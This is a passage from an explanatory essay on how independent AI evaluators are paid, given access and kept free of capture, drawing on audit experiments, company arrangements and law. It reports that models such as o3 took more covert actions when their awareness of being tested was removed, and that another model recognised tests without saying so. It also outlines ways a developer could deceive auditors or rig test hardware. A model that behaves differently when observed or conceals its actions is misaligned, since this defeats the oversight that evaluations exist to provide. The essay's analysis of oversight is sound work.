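3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, about one in five, soon after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing a number that would pass.

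The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, says audits were 80% more likely to give a falsely rosy picture under the old system. That understates the effect, because an 80% fall means false reports had been about five times as common. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the rules seem to have mattered more than the auditors' characters.

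Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. They had more reason to clean up once the regulator was likely to see their true emissions. Gujarat later adopted random assignment in its rules.

In terms of Tirole's condition, random assignment reduced k, since a plant could no longer promise next year's contract, while re-checks raised p and the accuracy payments raised B. But the experiment can't show which part of the package helped most, because the treated plants got all four parts together. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, probably too few to detect the differences. An AI regulator that copied only the cheapest part therefore could not assume it would get any of the benefit.

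Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a compulsory levy into a fund that they don't control, and the fund could pay evaluators the same fee whatever they found. If the levy were voluntary, a developer that disliked a report could stop paying.

Random assignment is harder for AI, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. If three evaluators are qualified for a task, each has a one-in-three chance of getting the same developer next time, so the developer still has some reason to do them favours and they have some reason to expect it.

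Re-checks, like the spot checks in peer prediction, work much better for faults that a second team can reproduce than for judgements about a model's hidden aims.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies still choose most of their own evaluators. The biggest change since September 2026 has been embedding, in which outsiders work inside a company with access closer to an employee's. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outsiders amid questions about the field's science and independence.

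In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and has signed a White House accord in which companies promised to use independent external auditors or evaluators.

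OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks from the company's models | Six staff with access like an employee's; no company veto, but some redactions |
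| Accenture | Anthropic | Attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
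| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

The fourth evaluator at OpenAI is Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. An evaluator that a developer might buy could gain from the sale, and a register of fees would not show that possible gain.

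Apollo's terms with OpenAI protect it against some kinds of pressure. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. The terms are weaker on what employees tell Apollo, which it may publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that information is missing, but they might never learn of an engineer's warning.

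### Who pays

Accenture's work with Anthropic shows why payment is still a problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. It also acknowledged that there are no standards for embedded evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps other businesses use AI, so it may have a commercial interest in good relations with AI companies beyond the evaluation fee.

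*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same outside evaluators appeared across developers, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. A small group of charities, companies and governments provided much of the funding. The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose.

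Charitable funding avoids direct payment by the developer, but it can disappear suddenly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the annual revenue of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept operating on its reserves. The tax filing doesn't explain the fall, which may only reflect when grants arrived. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Much of the next wave of charitable funding depends on AI companies listing on the stock market. A foundation can therefore have more to give when AI companies do well, even if it has no wish to influence an evaluator.

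Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, maps ties among the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, including shared funders and staff who move between companies, charities and evaluators. He argues that passing money from AI fortunes through a charity doesn't make the evaluators independent, and asks whether the public would accept the same arrangement for oil or tobacco. His evidence doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, and he says his concern is the structure and how it looks to the public.

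METR partly guards against capture by accepting no payment from AI companies and refusing donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its money comes from many foundations, with some from a contract with the European AI Office. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing any one donor may matter less. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman uses the same test to criticise the field. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is evidence against simple favouritism, but they can't show which questions a more distant evaluator would have asked.

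The length of funding matters as well as its source. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which looks mainly at African institutions, finds that short projects can produce good evaluations but not a permanent ability to evaluate. To follow a model through its updates, an evaluator needs staff, computing power and a mandate lasting several years. It is also freer to displease a developer if it does not need a new grant within six months.

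### What evaluators need to see

Independent funding for evaluators is of little use if the developer controls the evidence. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for looking inside models, mainly because many models can now detect when they are being tested. This is what worries the alignment researcher on the panel of five.

In one of Apollo's experiments with OpenAI, the model o3 sometimes reasoned that it was probably in a test. When the experimenters removed these thoughts from its reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send messages and read answers could not have run this experiment, and could have underestimated the problem by nearly half.

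Reading a model's written reasoning isn't always enough either. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview and found signs that it recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned this in only 0.8%. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the model's full reasoning, records of its internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train it further. It also wants them to be able to use any method the developer has for making the model less aware of tests. Apollo's general rule is that outsiders should get whatever the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

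Apollo makes its money from evaluations and would benefit from this access, but the o3 result doesn't depend on Apollo's motives. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and add that evaluators also need information and time. To interpret a model's answers, an evaluator may need to know how the model was trained, and may need more than 20 working days to design, run and repeat good tests. They acknowledge that deeper access could help someone steal a model or learn how to defeat its safeguards. Other industries limit such risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of who opened each file.

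Access can encourage capture, as the tester's three weeks in the developer's offices may have done. Nuclear regulators face the same problem when they station resident inspectors at power plants. The American regulator moves its inspectors to another site after some years. Evaluators could likewise rotate their embedded staff, though they would lose some of what those staff had learned.

### How much assurance an audit can give

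*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to trust an audit's conclusion.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this level as the best of current practice and a reasonable minimum for advanced AI. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change their conclusion. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

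AAL-4 is so demanding because a deceptive developer could lie in interviews, show auditors a different model from the one it uses, edit its logs, or train another model that it never mentions. The auditors would have to know that the records are complete as well as accurate, which probably requires accounting for all the company's computing.

Even a small gap in a developer's record of its chip use could hide a lot of computing. Suppose a developer has 100,000 advanced chips and can account for 92% of their use over 90 days. The missing 8% comes to 17.3 million chip-hours, enough to train six models like DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model when it appeared in late 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for that model's full training.

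The proposal also has rules against capture. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. A government-backed body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Audit findings would expire when their assumptions stopped being true, for instance after a major change to the model. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and other evaluators, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but the paper is unusually frank about how little today's audits can guarantee.

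### Evidence that does not depend on its holder

Some techniques reduce the need to trust whoever holds the evidence. In the simplest, a developer commits to a file, such as a test log, in advance. It combines the file with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. It then publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file and the number secret. Changing a single character later would produce a different fingerprint, so an evaluator who eventually receives the file and the number can check that they are the originals. Without the random number, outsiders could guess the contents of a short file, such as the word "pass", and check their guess against the fingerprint.

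Evaluators can also make commitments. If the tester published a fingerprint of her questions before the test and revealed the questions afterwards, the developer would know that she hadn't changed them to suit the answers. But a commitment proves only that nobody altered the file after a certain date, and the file could have been false from the start. A developer could also commit to 20 test logs and reveal only the best one, unless it has to number every test and account for all of them.

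Secure hardware can provide evidence about the test itself. Some chips have a protected area, called a secure enclave, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The evaluator and developer agree on a program, and the enclave loads it with the model and the test questions. The chip then uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a statement containing fingerprints of the program, model, questions and results. The evaluator checks the signature and learns which test ran on which model, without seeing the model. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran safety benchmarks this way.

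This requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's physical security instead. Physical security is a serious weakness, since the developer may own the building that houses the chips. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys and forge such statements. Even a genuine statement shows only that the tested model passed. To know that customers get the same model, the evaluator would need similar statements from the computers that serve customers.

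A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result. It reveals nothing else about the secret inputs and does not rely on a special chip. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a committed model gave certain answers without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools need to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on large computations.

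Evaluators could also borrow a method from nuclear arms control, where inspectors and their hosts distrust each other's equipment. The host supplies several identical machines. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take others apart to look for tampering. Suppose a developer supplies ten machines, and the inspectors use one and dismantle four. If the developer has rigged two of the ten, it succeeds only if the inspectors use one rigged machine and don't dismantle the other:

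2/10 × 5/9 ≈ 11%.

Rigging one machine gives it a 10% chance, rigging three gives it about 8%, and it can't do better than 11%. This assumes that the inspectors recognise tampering when they see it.

Joint testing by governments reduces reliance on any one of them. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release. A developer that wanted to hide a bad result would have had to mislead or influence two governments. The protection is weaker if both receive the same doctored model, or if allies share an interest in their companies' success. Joint testing by rival governments would be harder to corrupt but also harder to arrange. Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which some people thought unlikely because they compete.

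### What the law requires

European rules on outside evaluation go further than American state rules, but they leave companies much of the choice. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, also asks them to bring in qualified independent external evaluators. It allows exceptions, including for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that searched early but found nobody suitable.

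Under the code, these evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain what this means in practice. The code is more specific about companies' in-house evaluators, who, as Apollo notes, should be able to examine a model's internal activity where appropriate.

The act also lets the European AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. This is closer to the Gujarat system, because the company doesn't choose its examiner. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds work on AI risk, describes the office as the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over the most advanced AI. The office gained those powers on 2 August 2026.

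California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report how much they used outside evaluators for a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law, as signed, required an independent audit. An earlier California bill would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

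Financial auditors in the United States face much stricter rules. After Enron, Congress banned them from selling many other services to companies they audit, limited how long one partner can lead an audit, and set a one-year wait before certain auditors can take a senior finance job with a client. It also gave a public board the power to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their own auditors, though, so the main conflict of interest remains.

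The AI Evaluator Forum has written voluntary rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes them as minimum conditions on access to models, on pay that depends on the result, and on when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. A developer that dislikes these conditions can choose an evaluator who doesn't insist on them.

### Do evaluations give companies cover?

Some critics think better rules for evaluators miss the point. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that the burden of proof should fall on companies, and that evaluators have reversed it, because companies can carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. The essay notes that evaluators admit they can't show that a system is safe, and it quotes UK AISI's statement that its tests are not comprehensive safety assessments. A company can still say that outsiders tested its model,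 and a hurried politician may conclude that no law is needed.

Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results can also benefit companies, because they advertise how capable a model is. Developers can encourage such results through the access they grant and the findings they highlight. Evaluators may then look like part of the company's publicity even when their findings are critical.

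In defense of evaluators, a commenter on the essay replied that regulation does exist, and that evaluators' work often helped to get it passed and taken seriously. METR has also tried to prevent exaggerated claims about its role. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work on them consisted of informal pilots. And when METR reviews a company's argument that a model is safe, the company has to make the argument first, which puts at least some of the burden of proof on the company, as the critics want.

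The political evidence is mixed. Europe has written outside evaluation into its rules, so evaluations and regulation can support each other. In September, Curi found that the White House preferred the industry to police itself, and that companies were looking for evaluators while they waited for legislation or further government action. Critics fear this situation, though it doesn't show that evaluations delayed a law. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary measures were good but that relying on goodwill was not enough.

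In practice, the burden of proof depends largely on what happens if an evaluation is unfinished on the planned launch date. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer can gain by answering its evaluators slowly if the launch goes ahead anyway, but loses money by doing so if the launch has to wait for their report. The evaluators could then hold up a safe model, so somebody other than the developer would need the power to set them a deadline.
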